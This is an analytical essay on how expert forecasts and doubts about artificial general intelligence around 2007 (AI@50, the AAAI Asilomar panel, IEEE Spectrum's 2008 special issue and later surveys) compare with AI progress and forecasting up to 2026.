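Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the often-quoted overall median of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 responses, partly because they knew the surveyors, who had hosted the conferences. If the four groups count equally, the average of their medians is 2047.

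Very few respondents thought the goal unreachable. Only 7 of the 170, or 4 per cent, ticked "never" when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, although 28 ticked it for a 90 per cent chance. The gap between this 4 per cent and the 41 per cent at AI@50 does not show that the sceptics had changed their minds within seven years, because the two questions work differently. In 2013, a researcher who saw a 70 per cent chance that machines would eventually be able to do most jobs would have named a year for the 50 per cent chance and ticked "never" for the 90 per cent one. At AI@50 she could have given only one answer. The 2013 question also asked about "most professions", a much lower bar than the "every aspect of human intelligence" used at AI@50.

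Respondents may not have considered their answers very carefully, either. About 30 people ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, but most of them must have either given a year by which it would probably exist or left that question blank.

The survey is also several years too late to be direct evidence about 2007. Neural networks had just begun to win important image recognition contests when the first questionnaires went out, and this may have made some researchers more optimistic.

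### The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures

AAAI produced a better-documented judgment by established researchers, much closer to 2007. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the members to consider what successes AI might have and when, including the prospect that computers would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence in various ways.

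The panel represented the mainstream unusually well. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, Barbara Grosz, a leading researcher on language, and Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 desert race for driverless cars. Andrew Ng had helped organise the 2005 workshop on human-level AI, and Tom Dietterich had spoken at it, so at least some members had engaged with the subject. But no member was a leader of the AGI community.

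After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the panel's members met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a new way of altering genes. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the association with responsible science but rejected the comparison in other respects. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research to deal with a sudden advance, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

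The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. All three doubts concern what might happen once machines are very capable. The chairs did not say that human-level AI was impossible, and they gave no date for it, although the panel's terms of reference had mentioned timing. A member could have agreed with every sceptical sentence in the interim report and still expected human-level AI by 2040.

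In their survey, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The most-cited authors gave medians of 5 and 50 per cent, and the AGI group gave 15 and 90 per cent. So the typical leading author who replied doubted that machines would become superhuman within two years of reaching human level, but thought it as likely as not within thirty.

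Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and very little of the panel's reasoning, so its scepticism is hard to assess. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different versions of it. The group also proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. These recommendations fit together awkwardly, because researchers who still had to work out what an intelligence explosion would be were not in a strong position to reassure anyone about its probability. They could reasonably have thought every version they had heard of unlikely, but then it would have helped to name those versions.

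The panel did not dismiss long-term questions as a waste of time. Its members agreed that researchers should look for better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, to avoid surprises. They wanted more work on privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning and how sure they are of it, and on systems that pass control smoothly between people and programs. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malicious software that learns and reasons about its victims. A group on law and ethics considered who should pay when a system that makes its own decisions causes harm, and how people would respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

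This agenda has much in common with Norvig's case for tools that work with people. It also gives some support to the claim that AGI was not worth working on in 2009, since the group wanted to shift attention from radical outcomes to shorter-term problems. But the group was advising the public and researchers on what to worry about, and its interim report contains no recommendation against research on general intelligence.

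The panel also made its discussions public. IJCAI (2009), the programme of one of the field's largest conferences, lists an hour-long session on 15 July at which six members presented highlights to their colleagues. A 2012 book about the singularity reprinted the chairs' summary, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), together with a reply that called better collaboration between people and computers the most important measure for a good outcome. Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces the study of that name back to the panel. The study is meant to last a century, which suggests that the people who started it thought the long run was worth discussing.

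### *IEEE Spectrum*'s sceptics

Writers who want to show that experts rejected AGI often quote a collection of opinions from the June 2008 special issue on the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering society. Much of the issue was not about AGI. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor's introduction, mainly attacks the hope that people will soon escape death by uploading their minds to computers. A reader could find that hope absurd and still expect a machine to do any office job.

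IEEE Spectrum asked ten "tech luminaries" about the Singularity and published their answers and occupations in *The Singularity* (2008). Only two of them, Hofstadter and Jeff Hawkins, were trying to understand or build general intelligence. Hofstadter's doubts about the next couple of centuries come from this collection. Hawkins, whose company was developing a memory system based on the human cortex, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. He rejected only runaway growth, partly because intelligence depends on experience and training, which take time, and partly because exponential growth always runs out of resources.

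The firmest rejections came from people in other fields. Steven Pinker, a psychologist of language, saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and compared it with the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, didn't believe in technological singularities. Gordon Moore, an Intel co-founder whose observation about the growth of computing power is one of the main supports for Kurzweil's argument, thought a singularity was unlikely, at least for a long time. He said he didn't know why he felt that way, but mentioned that people have hands and bodies as well as intellects.

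Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft, also appears on later lists of AGI sceptics, but he told the magazine that he basically supported the notion. He just had trouble seeing which steps would keep the exponential growth going.

Optimists also came from outside AI. According to a blogger's summary, *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), only three of the ten expected the Singularity within 70 years. They were John Casti, who built computer simulations of systems such as stock markets; Eric Hahn, a software investor; and Jim Fruchterman, who had pioneered programs that read printed text and by then ran a non-profit technology company. Fruchterman's earlier work was an example of narrow AI, but none of the three was known for research on general intelligence.

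The brain scientists in the issue were mostly doubtful about the near future, though they disagreed about what is possible in principle. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, held that consciousness depends only on natural laws, so a machine could in theory have it. They thought a system's consciousness depends on how much information it integrates as a single whole. A camera with a million light sensors can record an enormous number of different pictures, but each sensor works alone, so the camera integrates nothing. On their account, a machine could be conscious without emotions, language or long-term memory, but they thought people were a very long way from building a conscious machine.

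The neurobiologist Steven Rose went further and denied that anyone could transfer a human self from a body to a computer, because that self had developed in a social and emotional animal. His objection applies only to uploading. Gerry Rubin, who directed a laboratory that was mapping the fruit fly's brain, came closer to giving a timetable. He called the fly's brain a 20-year problem and thought that solving it would bring scientists one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At that pace, understanding the human mind would take a century. That is a serious obstacle to Kurzweil's route, but much less of one for someone like Norvig or Nilsson, who did not plan to copy a brain.

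Rodney Brooks was the only leading AI researcher to write an essay for the issue. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), he argued that people are machines themselves, so there is no reason in principle why they could not build one with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. He wrote that people would one day create an AGI, but strongly suspected that it would not be before 2030. He said it would need the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He thought that achieving all four would require fundamental breakthroughs and might take 10 years or 100. He also allowed that some essential part of intelligence might not be computational.

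Brooks was a prominent critic of the Singularity, but he didn't dismiss AGI. His list of four abilities also partly addresses the complaint that nobody could define the goal, since a psychologist could test a machine on each one.

### Who held which doubt

The evidence is strongest that established AI researchers thought AGI was far off. Most voters at AI@50 expected to wait more than fifty years or forever, Brooks and Hofstadter expected a long wait, and the researchers on the AAAI panel found their field's pace disappointing. The AGI community disagreed, at least about the length of the wait. Its members at the 2009 conference gave a machine an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, much later than Goertzel and Voss had suggested at the Singularity Summit.

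Insiders who thought AGI impossible are harder to find. The 50 people who said "never" at AI@50 are the only large group, and the architecture question suggests that a good many of them were thinking of something more than human-level performance. If the remaining 28 all believed that no machine could ever match people, they would be a substantial minority, 23 per cent of the voters, but most of the audience would still have believed in the long-run prospect. The outright denials from scientists in *IEEE Spectrum* were mostly about the Singularity or uploading.

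Polls are a poor way to count people who think AGI is badly defined, because anyone who considers a question meaningless has a good reason not to answer it. Müller and Bostrom found that the term "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance and replaced it, but one expert still wrote back that he could not say what a typical human is. They eventually persuaded him to respond. Others with the same objection may have deleted the email, so this kind of scepticism was probably more common than the results suggest.

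None of the surveys included a question on whether AGI was worth working on at the time, and Nilsson's example shows that a distant forecast doesn't settle that question. Müller and Bostrom described general AI as merely a long-term guiding idea for most current research, which fits what researchers worked on day to day. A pollster could have checked whether that was a considered judgment about priorities by asking the professors at AI@50 whether they would encourage a good student to write a thesis on AGI.

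## How the judgments of 2007 compare with later progress

By October 2026, time had run out for only the most optimistic forecasts of 2007. Voss had told the Singularity Summit that AGI would almost certainly take less than ten years, but in September 2017 nobody had anything like it. The most celebrated AI system of the time, DeepMind's AlphaGo, had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before, but it could do nothing except play Go. Goertzel's nine years ended in 2016, though he had added "If We Really, Really Try", and he could fairly say that very few people did. Most of the other dates from the period still lie ahead:

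| Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: a Singularity in nine years, with enough effort | 2016 | Did not happen, but few people made the effort |
| Voss: AGI in less than ten years | 2017 | Wrong |
| Legg: an even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil: machines match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Norvig's joke: human-level intelligence | 2030 | Open |
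| Brooks: probably no AGI before 2030 | 2030 | Open, unless AGI already exists |
| Most AI@50 voters: more than 50 years, or never | 2056 | Open |
| Hofstadter: probably no AGI for a couple of centuries | About 2200 | Open, unless AGI already exists |

Hardly anyone in 2007 would have thought it worth asking whether AGI already existed. In September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed it had reached AGI. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether they agreed.

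### When "not near" became disputable

For well over a decade, events were consistent with the sceptics' view on timing. Specialised programs kept improving, but each new ability came in a separate program. About a year after the release of Asirra, the security check with a dozen photographs of cats and dogs, a researcher wrote a program that classified a single photograph correctly 82.7 per cent of the time. It could therefore get all twelve right in about 10 per cent of attempts (0.827¹²). By early 2014 a program that could only tell cats from dogs had won a public contest with 98.9 per cent accuracy on single photographs, or about 88 per cent for all twelve.

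In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI when machines would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and 92.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. In a contest that summer to interpret sentences like Winograd's about the committee and the parade permit, the best entry scored 58 per cent, not much better than guessing.

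Language models passed 90 per cent accuracy on such sentences in 2019. The following year, OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a new task, such as correcting grammar or answering trivia questions, without being retrained, after seeing a few examples in the user's request. GPT-3 was often wrong, but this kind of transfer had been missing in 2007.

AI researchers began to expect human-level machines sooner between 2022 and 2023. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences gave 2060 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, almost the same date as in a similar 2016 survey. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so differences in who was surveyed may explain some of the change. The answers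 also depended on the wording of the question. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 2023 respondents did not expect machines to be able to do all of them until 2116.

In November 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI* described AGI as having moved from a subject of philosophical debate to one of near-term practical relevance. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, dates the change to the same few years. He says in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that general AI started to work "quite suddenly in historic terms".

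It was safe to say that AGI was not near until about 2020, but from 2023 well-informed people could reasonably dispute it. A 2007 forecast that AGI was at least ten years away was correct, and a forecast that it was fifty years away might still prove correct.

### Norvig's components, twenty years on

Language models surprised Norvig as well. In the Digital Disruption interview, he recalls that when he began graduate work on language in 1980, he and his colleagues saw two problems. They had to work out the grammar and the definitions of words, and they had to work out what goes on in the head of someone who understands a sentence. They expected the second problem to be the hard part, because somebody would first have to discover how thinking works. The people who built language models instead started with a network that had little built in except mechanisms for learning and for attention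 to the relevant words, and trained it on billions of words. Norvig thinks nobody really anticipated that this would work.

A language model is a probability distribution over the next word, given the words so far. It assigns a text of *n* words the probability

P(*w*₁, …, *wₙ*) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*wₙ* | *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁).

Google's translation system of 2007 contained a model of this kind, the factor P(*e*), which it estimated by counting short sequences of words. A modern model estimates such probabilities with a neural network that can use thousands of earlier words. It can predict the next word of a detective story better if it has worked out who committed the crime.

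By this account, some of the six components Norvig had listed at the Summit proved unnecessary, at least for breadth. Nobody gave ChatGPT a probabilistic first-order logic. It also didn't operate online in Norvig's sense, because its builders kept its parameters fixed after training, while people used it. Learning and large amounts of data mattered more than almost anyone had expected, and training on so much text required efficiency. Hierarchical representation was needed too, but the networks developed it in their layers without anyone designing it. So the optimist's reply to the list was largely right, since one learning method supplied several of the items together.

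Some of the missing items may still be needed to reach AGI. Norvig wants models to reason better and to have a closer connection to the physical world. He says LeCun agrees about what is missing but wants to abandon the current approach and start again, whereas Norvig would keep improving it. Explicit logic may also be returning in another form. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs to manipulate symbols, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra creates and uses symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work. His comment appears in a forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

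Norvig's argument from economic growth still fits the data, but later progress in AI shows its weakness. He says that in the last hundred years, US growth has visibly departed from its steady trend only during the Great Depression and the Second World War. Even the arrival of office computers does not show up. If AI changed from specific to general programs around 2022, as he also thinks, then one of the largest changes in the field's history does not show up either.

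His forecast that there would be no "big bang" has been more accurate. He says that if somebody had produced today's chatbots all at once in 1990, everyone would have agreed that AGI had arrived, but people resisted the idea because the improvements came gradually. He also notes that the leading laboratories have stayed roughly level, which he would not expect if one team's system had begun to improve itself explosively.

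### Goertzel's two claims about Google

After visiting Google, Goertzel made two claims in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* that later events have tested. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, the company would buy it rather than build it, and he argued that a team focused on code and data would not produce one.

Google bought DeepMind, a company founded to build general AI, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Goertzel was right that Google would find it easier to acquire such a group than to grow one. But DeepMind had not built an AGI when Google bought it. Its best-known result at the time was a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and its engineers had to train it separately for each game.

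In 2017 a team of Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all the well-known language models. They had developed it for machine translation and tested it from English into German and French, using BLEU scores. The technology that eventually gave AI systems their breadth therefore came from the kind of shared task that seemed to discourage work on general intelligence, and from the coding culture that Goertzel thought was wrong for such work.

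His second claim has held up less well. In June 2007, within weeks of his visit, Google engineers presented *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, for which they had counted word sequences in two trillion words of text. Thirteen years later, GPT-3 learned from text in a far better way, but its makers had not first worked out the essence of cognition. They took a known design, made it about a hundred times larger than their previous model and trained it on much of the web. Today's models can also easily work out from the rest of a sentence that a boat is going through a lock on a canal.

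Goertzel has two possible defences. First, Norvig credits "a few very clever ideas for algorithms" along with scale, so concepts did play some part. Second, Goertzel's claim was about AGI, so if language models are not AGI, he can still say that code and data have produced only a remarkable toolbox. He clearly underestimated how broad a system code and data could produce, but whether he was wrong about AGI depends on whether the systems of 2026 count as AGI.

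### What general-purpose systems could do in 2026

METR, which ran the experiments with programmers, also measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put the horizon at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

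A system that succeeds half the time is not one an employer can leave alone. Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to fail at any point in its work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then

0.5^(*t*/16).

If a system were equally likely to fail in each minute of work and completed 80 per cent of tasks that take about 5 hours, it would have to stick to tasks of about 14 minutes to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Real systems don't fail so evenly, but the example shows how a system can complete many long tasks and still be unreliable. OpenAI's own figures also suggest this. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

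ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Wang and Goertzel meant by general intelligence. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI announced that *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 99.9 per cent, and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

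ARC Prize obtained the 99.9 per cent score with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, but Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare companies. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra's main competitor had no published result. Even 62.7 per cent is a very large rise in six months, and it is hard to explain by memorised answers if the environments were really new.

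ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. In the same article, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

### Two readings of the same systems

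Norvig reached his view well before Astra. In 2023, he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI had already been achieved. They listed five ways in which the language models of the time were general. The models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sound as well as text, worked in dozens of languages, and could learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. They considered the last of these the most important because it extends a system's abilities from what it saw in training to whatever a user can describe.

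Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had very little memory, but its operators could program it for many different calculations, and later machines improved on it without becoming more general in that sense. They expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way. They also distinguished the claim that a system will fail a test, which evidence can settle, from the claim that a system isn't intelligent unless it was built in a particular way. They rejected the second kind of criticism, and thought that if passing a test was not enough, the critics should write a better one.

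Marcus and Ernest Davis answered within days. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), they accused their opponents of moving the goalposts and reported that Legg also thought the bar had been lowered. Marcus had consulted Legg and Goertzel the year before about what AGI meant. His definition, repeated in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, requires flexible and general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The models of 2023 invented facts, made illegal chess moves and could not reliably multiply two five-digit numbers, a task that Davis and Marcus noted a nine-year-old could do.

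They also argued that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, whereas people who worked on robots, planning or games mostly used other methods. This objection is weak, because a person has general intelligence and still uses a calculator. Their point about reliability is much better. Several of their examples are out of date, since a system that solves research problems in mathematics is unlikely to fail at multiplication. But the requirement for reliability still applies, because a system that often has to be rescued before it succeeds is not as reliable as a competent professional.

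Marcus has adjusted his assessments as the systems improved. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a “dress rehearsal” for AGI* (2025), he called language models useful, but thought that AGI would have to deliver the revolution their developers had promised. He later accepted reports that Astra was a genuine advance. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange and criticises Huang for never saying what he meant by AGI. It also criticises Marcus, who had helped with a published definition but then argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

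The two readings disagree more about whether AGI needs reliability as well as breadth than about what the systems can do. Norvig has the better case on breadth, because the models of 2023 were already a different kind of system from Deep Blue or SYSTRAN. A group that included two philosophers also concluded, in a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. But the usage of 2007 supports Marcus on one point, because the founders of the AGI community emphasised the ability to keep learning from experience. Someone who teaches a new employee about tax forms expects her to remember it next month. A language model can learn from the text it is given, but by itself it keeps nothing after the conversation ends, so engineers have to store notes for it or train it again.

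Human-level AI is a further step, and by Nilsson's test it had not arrived in 2026, whoever is right about AGI. His list of jobs included dishwasher and roofer's helper, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that manual labour was still a major challenge. Of the four childhood abilities that Brooks named in 2008, language has advanced most clearly, while a 6-year-old's dexterity remains hard to reproduce.

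### How the four doubts have fared

The claim that AGI is impossible has weakened the most. AI systems can now attempt almost any written task. This does not refute the claim, since someone can always say that whatever the systems still lack is impossible to build, but they now lack less. Robots and other systems with bodies are still far behind people, but in 2025 an AAAI panel said there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacle to their reaching human-level performance.

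The judgment that AGI was badly defined has held up best. Norvig says there is no clear definition of AGI, and that what people require of it varies by five, six or seven orders of magnitude. McDermott could point to September 2026, when the head of one company said that AGI had arrived and the organisation whose test had impressed everyone declined to agree. *A Definition of AGI*, which has more than thirty authors, was an attempt to solve this problem with a measurable standard. The standard is whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

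However, the dispute over definitions is also a sign of progress. McCarthy observed that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary, and gave Mount Everest as an example. In 2007 nobody needed to know exactly where AGI began, because every system clearly fell short of it. People argue about the boundary now because systems are close enough to it for its exact location to matter.

The judgment that AGI was "not worth working on now" is harder to assess, because nobody can test how a different plan would have turned out. Most of the ingredients of later general systems came from specialised research. Work on computer vision showed how well large networks could learn, work on translation produced the transformer, and video game sales funded the development of the chips these systems used. The complete AGI designs of 2007, such as Novamente, contributed little. A young researcher who took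 David's advice and improved translation would have done more for AGI than by joining most AGI projects.

But it was mostly people aiming for AGI who turned these ingredients into general systems. OpenAI, founded in 2015, stated this aim openly and was willing to spend heavily on making a language model larger when there was no obvious product in it. The advice to concentrate on specialised work was therefore good for most of the field, but AGI benefited from the few people who ignored it.

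The idea that specialised tools would be enough has held up less well. Norvig gives the example of spreadsheets, which some people in the 1980s expected to replace most accountants. But adding up columns was a small part of the job. Accountants mainly had to decide which column an expense belonged in, and spreadsheets couldn't help with that. He thinks current AI systems may be the first that can do this messy part. If so, their value comes from doing work that specialised software left to people.

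### What persists of the old stance

AAAI returned to these questions in March 2025 with *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report that combined the views of 24 experienced researchers with a survey of 475 people. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel, took part again, as did Brooks and Russell. Norvig and Bengio contributed to the chapter on AGI. Of those surveyed, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and about 20 per cent were students.

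The survey's best-known result is that 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body, so the 76 per cent may be a share of far fewer than the full 475 respondents. If 40 per cent had answered the questions on AGI, for example, the 76 per cent would represent about 144 people. Those who chose a topic may also differ from those who skipped it.

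The result also doesn't show when researchers expect AGI. Someone who expects a new method to produce it would have answered "unlikely" whether they expect it in 2028 or 2128. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's researchers named several gaps in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no human-like memory of past events. Anyone who thinks closing these gaps will take new ideas is close to McCarthy's position in 2007, and McCarthy would not give a date.

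When respondents had to choose between priorities, 77 per cent chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent chose the direct pursuit of AGI. This resembles the old preference for useful specialised work, but the reason has changed. Many researchers in 2007 avoided AGI because they expected nothing to come of it. In 2025, 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which suggests that they took the possibility of AGI seriously. However, 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety measures were ready.

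AAAI's panel linked the remaining caution to the field's several AI winters, after which researchers had learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Bostrom. The panel also admitted that some speculation had come true. It suggested that even in 2020, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system by telling it in plain English to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. The survey is now out of date in one respect, because it predates the long task horizons and ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026. Kautz said at the time that even AI researchers' impressions lagged a year or two behind the technology.

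Norvig's attitude has changed the least. He thinks general systems exist, but as in 2007, he finds AGI an unhelpful focus and would rather improve existing tools.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Expert forecasts in 2026 still covered a wide range. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Together the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

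Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, were much earlier. In July 2026 its users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second date is only three years after Kurzweil's.

The experts gave 2050, the same year that the most-cited AI authors gave in 2012 and 2013, but for a harder milestone. The earlier survey was about AI matching a typical human in most professions, and the later one was about AI matching an exceptional professional in nearly all of them, so the shared date doesn't mean that opinion stayed the same. The experts may still be too cautious, as the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

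Forecasts of the economic effects vary even more. Norvig describes a meeting where economists and AI researchers were asked to forecast GDP about twenty years ahead. Their answers ranged from growth of 1,000 per cent to the complete destruction of civilisation. The median was growth of about 10 per cent, close to what China achieved when it adopted several decades of technology at once.

### Judging a forecast by what was known

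It is hard to fault the sceptics of 2007 for not foreseeing what language models would achieve, because nobody could then have run the decisive experiment of training a model on the scale of GPT-3. That training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer in the world in November 2007, IBM's Blue Gene/L, could do about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ a second, so it would have needed about 21 years. A researcher who proposed the experiment would also have had no evidence that the result would be worth having.

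McDermott objected that Kurzweil's charts left out the step from cheap computing to intelligence. His objection was sound but misleading. Networks trained on text later improved fairly predictably as their builders added computing power and data, which supplied a large part of the missing step. Kurzweil had not predicted this. He expected scientists to copy the methods of the brain, but nobody built a language model that way. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, his date will have been right, although he was largely wrong about how researchers would get there.

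A single outcome is also poor evidence about a probabilistic forecast. If Legg gave human-level AI an even chance by 2028, neither its arrival nor its absence by then would show by itself that he was wrong. Voss's forecast is easier to judge because he was almost certain.

A sceptic who dismissed every announcement of imminent human-level AI, from Simon's in 1965 to Webmind's in 2001, would have been right each time, and in 2007 she had good reason to dismiss the next one. If she made a mistake, it was to keep dismissing such claims after 2020 without looking at what the new systems could do.
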